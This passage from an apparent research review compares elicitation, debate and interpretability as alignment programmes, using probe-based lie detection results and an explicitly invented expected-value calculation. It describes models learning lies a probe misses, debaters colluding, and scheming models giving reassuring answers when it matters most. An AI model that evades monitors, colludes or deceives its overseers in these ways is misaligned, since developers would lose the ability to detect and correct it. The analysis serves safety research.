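| CosmosQA (common sense) | 87.5 | 87.9 (0.17) | 88.8 (0.57) | 89.8 |
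| AnthropicHH (preferred chat responses) | 48.8 | 49.5 (0.35) | 50.2 (0.70) | 50.8 |

The PGR rose substantially on every task, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, because the floor and ceiling were at most 3.9 points apart. On AnthropicHH, the student was close to chance even with true labels, so a PGR of 0.70 means very little. This limitation matters because predicting which response people prefer is the task closest to alignment training.

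Most of the gain depended on having several different debates. With a single teacher that had read one debate per question, the student was at most 0.2 points more accurate than with ordinary weak-to-strong training. Four teachers that had read the same debates did little better. Longer debates did not help, and the full method takes a lot of compute. The study is still the most direct evidence that debate can improve weak-to-strong training, but it used untrained debaters and models of similar size.

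*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) used debate to produce labels without a judge. Copies of a model discussed each question, and the majority answer became the training label. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this worked about as well as training on true labels, although repeating the process brought diminishing returns. The majority answer can be a common mistake, so this version of debate has the same weakness as unsupervised elicitation.

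### Using a probe to decide which answers need review

Interpretability can save an expensive evaluator's time. In a method from *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), a probe trained on a small set of known lies checks the answers that developers plan to use in training. A reliable but expensive evaluator reviews the answers the probe flags, and a cheap evaluator reviews the rest.

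*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, using simple formulas in place of both evaluators. When a question had one truthful and one deceptive answer, the deceptive answer won about 73% of the time if the probe missed it and about 12% if the probe caught it.

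With the probe set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of the smallest model's answers after training and 14% of the largest model's. The lower rate in the larger model is encouraging, but 14% is high for a probe set to miss only one lie in 100. This suggests that training pushed the models towards the kinds of lie the probe could not detect.

The costly evaluator was unnecessary during this training, because penalizing every flagged answer instead did not significantly increase deception. The results varied a lot, however, when the probe caught fewer lies.

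The method became impractical when the probe was trained on different kinds of data from the task it was checking, because it had to flag too many honest answers to keep catching 99% of lies. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 answers are lies and the probe catches 99% of them. The costly evaluator has 14,400 answers to review if the probe also flags 5% of the honest answers, and 54,900 if it flags half. A developer therefore needs known lies from the same kind of task, which are hardest to obtain where nobody can check the answers.

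### A calculation with invented numbers

These experiments are too few to show how much each programme would gain from more work, but a simple calculation can show which assumptions matter most. *Every gain and probability in it is invented for illustration.* The table gives the benefit, in arbitrary units, of one more unit of work on generalization-based elicitation (G), debate (D) and interpretability (I).

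| Situation | G | D | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models cooperate and judging works | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Models cooperate but judging fails | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Models scheme | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

"Judging works" means a judge can reach the right verdict with the help of a debate. The entries roughly follow the earlier comparison of conditions, where elicitation gains most when the model is cooperative but no judge can follow it, and interpretability gains most when the model's answers are dishonest.

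The expected gain is each entry multiplied by the probability of its situation, added up. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from top to bottom, the total for elicitation is:

0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.14

The next table compares this with a more pessimistic set of probabilities.

| Probabilities, in the same order | G | D | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.14 | 1.04 | 0.70 |
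| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Raising the probability of scheming from 20% to 50% reverses the ranking. If the probabilities of the two cooperative situations stay in their original ratio of five to three, elicitation ranks first when the probability of scheming is below about 33%, debate ranks first between 33% and 44%, and interpretability ranks first above 44%.

Small changes to other assumptions would also erase elicitation's lead in the top row. With the probability of scheming fixed at 0.2, elicitation and debate tie if the probability that judging fails is 0.25 instead of 0.3, or if elicitation's largest entry is about 1.67 instead of 2.0. The numbers are invented, so they aren't precise enough to rule out either change.

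#### Who would know that it worked?

The totals assume that a developer can use whatever the research produces, but an elicitation method that works is worth less if nobody can tell that it works. If this halves the value of elicitation and the other values stay the same, then with the original probabilities G falls from 1.14 to 0.57, below both debate (1.04) and interpretability (0.70).

Halving all three leaves the order unchanged, with elicitation at 0.57, debate at 0.52 and interpretability at 0.35. Doubts about validation therefore weaken the case for elicitation only to the extent that they apply more to it than to the other two. There is reason to think they do, because a debate leaves a transcript and a probe gives a reading that can contradict the model. The size of the difference is a guess, but even a small difference could change the ranking. If the other totals stay the same,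 elicitation falls behind debate when it loses more than 9% of its value, and behind interpretability when it loses more than 39%.

Better validation could restore some of the loss. If it raised the factor for elicitation from 0.5 to 0.7, G would rise from 0.57 to 0.80, a gain of about 0.23. That gain counts toward the research that improved validation. If one unit of interpretability work produced the improvement, interpretability's total would rise from 0.70 to about 0.93, more than elicitation's.

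The benefit of the same improvement would also grow with the amount of elicitation work, from zero with none to about 0.68 with three units. In this respect the two programmes are complements, and a funder who supports only one would lose some of the benefit.

#### A disagreement about scheming

The bottom row of the first table depends on the view that interpretability is the best response to scheming. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, nearly conclude the opposite. They consider debate the only affordable technique that is not especially vulnerable to models that pretend to be aligned, because formal results suggest that honest debaters can win. Their example of an interpretability method is representation engineering, which finds directions in a model's activations for concepts such as honesty and then changes them. They think a model that pretends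 to be aligned could defeat this method.

If debate's 0.7 and interpretability's 1.5 trade places, the results are very different:

| Probabilities, in the same order | G | D | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.14 | 1.20 | 0.54 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.60 |

Debate now ranks first in both cases, and its lead grows with greater pessimism about scheming. However, Dung and Mai say collusion between debaters is a clear way debate could fail, and two copies of a scheming model would have a reason to collude. They describe their analysis as exploratory, and it relies more on theory than on experiments.

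### False confidence

Halving the value of elicitation treats an unrecognized failure as wasted work, but such a failure can also cause harm. In the example of the million lines of code, an engineer who knows that nobody has checked the program might run it on an isolated machine. If a model trained by elicitation wrongly classifies the code as safe, the engineer might instead run it on the company's main servers, where it could do damage that the isolated machine would have prevented.

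The table gives elicitation a small positive value even when models scheme. That may be too high, because a scheming model would give the reassuring answer where it mattered most. In such cases, the entry for elicitation should be negative.

Research can make this problem worse. Suppose another year of work raises scores on the idealized datasets that Canavan and colleagues criticized, but does not make the methods more reliable. That work may mainly persuade developers to trust the methods. Work that exposes a hidden weakness could be more useful, even if it lowers the scores.

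The harm from a wrong elicited answer also depends on how developers use it. The harm is greatest when the answer is the only reason to trust a model, and much smaller when developers keep their other safeguards and use the answer only as a reason to investigate further. Even then, a wrong answer that agrees with the other evidence may make people less careful.

Elicitation probably carries the greatest risk of false confidence, but debate and interpretability can create it too, so a fair comparison has to account for that risk in all three.

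### Diminishing returns and shared failures

The table gives the value of the next unit of work, which will fall as a programme grows. In the previous section's simple model of crowding, one more researcher adds k/n. If elicitation starts with ten researchers and a gain of 1.14, an eleventh reduces the gain from further work to about 1.04, level with debate. The calculation could therefore support moving a few people to the programme with the highest total, but not moving everyone there.

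The ranking also assumes that the three gains are independent, but a second method adds little safety if it fails in the same situations as the first.

Dung and Mai compare seven safety techniques across seven general ways to fail. By their account, weak-to-strong training and debate share five of these:

- AI capabilities advance very far or very suddenly.
- The AI systems involved collude.
- Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more widely.
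- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models extend what they learned in alignment training in dangerous ways.

Representation engineering shares only one weakness with debate, dangerous generalization. It shares two with weak-to-strong training, dangerous generalization and deceptive alignment. By this count, interpretability is the most useful addition to either of the others, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining it with debate. But the count is a crude measure, because some weaknesses are much more likely than others.

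*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect debate and unsupervised elicitation to overlap. It shows that debate without outside feedback searches for a set of answers to which the pretrained model assigns high joint probability. Internal coherence maximization has a closely related goal, which is to find labels that predict one another. Both methods should work well when the pretrained model's predictions are close to the truth and could go wrong otherwise.

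This does not prove that the two methods make the same mistakes. Debate before a judge also differs from the version Qiu and colleagues analyse, because a judge who looks up a source or runs a program brings in information from outside the model. But if a developer uses debate without such a judge to validate unsupervised elicitation, agreement between the two methods may be weak evidence that the elicitation worked.

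### Which inputs have evidence behind them?

The calculation depends on how much another unit of work would improve a method, but experiments measure how well the method works today. No experiment has compared the three programmes on the same task with equal effort, so all nine gains are judgements, some better supported than others.

| Input | Evidence | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Gains when models cooperate and judging works | Weak-to-strong training and debate both help on some tasks with known answers | The ratio between them |
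| Elicitation's 2.0 when judging fails | A few tests in which a model was much better than its human supervisors | Whether the results carry over to questions nobody can check |
| Gains when models scheme | Audits and tests on models trained to lie or hide aims | Whether real scheming would look similar, and whether debate or interpretability copes better |
| Probability that judging works | Debate experiments with mixed results | How often it will work for more capable models |
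| Probability of scheming | Incidents and tests that mostly fit reward hacking | Nearly all of it |
| Validation factor of 0.5 | Tests in which elicitation followed a feature other than truth | The number itself, and how much lower it should be than for the others |

The probability that judging works is the easiest of these estimates to improve with further experiments. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Debate helped in three of their five pairs of models, but this doesn't imply a probability of 60%, because the pairs are not a random sample of the cases developers will face, and a program could check the answers to all the tasks.

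The ranking depends most on the probability of scheming, which is also the assumption with the least evidence. More tests may not settle that probability, because a scheming model that recognized the tests could behave well throughout. Two funders could therefore agree on the results of every experiment and still rank the programmes differently because they assume different probabilities of scheming.
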